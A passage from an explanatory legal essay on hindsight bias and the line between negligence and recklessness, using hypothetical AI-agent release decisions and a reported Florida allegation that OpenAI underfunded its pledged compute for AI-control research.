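People often judge a decision by how it turned out. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods. About three-quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city negligent for not taking the precaution. The deaths in the water example do not show that the 3% estimate was wrong, and neither would 97 safe releases out of 100. The outcome decides whether there is a loss to compensate, but a jury has to judge the company's care by what the company knew or should have known before the release.

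A developer can also knowingly take a risk without being reckless. Suppose it accepts the $20 million delay but refuses a second one, which in the negligence example cost more than it saved. It then releases the agent knowing that a 1% chance of harm remains. If the accident happens, a plaintiff's lawyer can truthfully tell the jury that the developer knew people might die. But on these figures the release was not negligent, so it was not reckless either.

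Florida alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to research on controlling advanced AI, then provided only 1% to 2%, mostly on its oldest hardware. If this is true, OpenAI fell far short of its pledge, but the pledge was fraudulent only if OpenAI never meant to keep it. Diverting the computing power to products might still be careless or even reckless, depending on what the research was meant to prevent.
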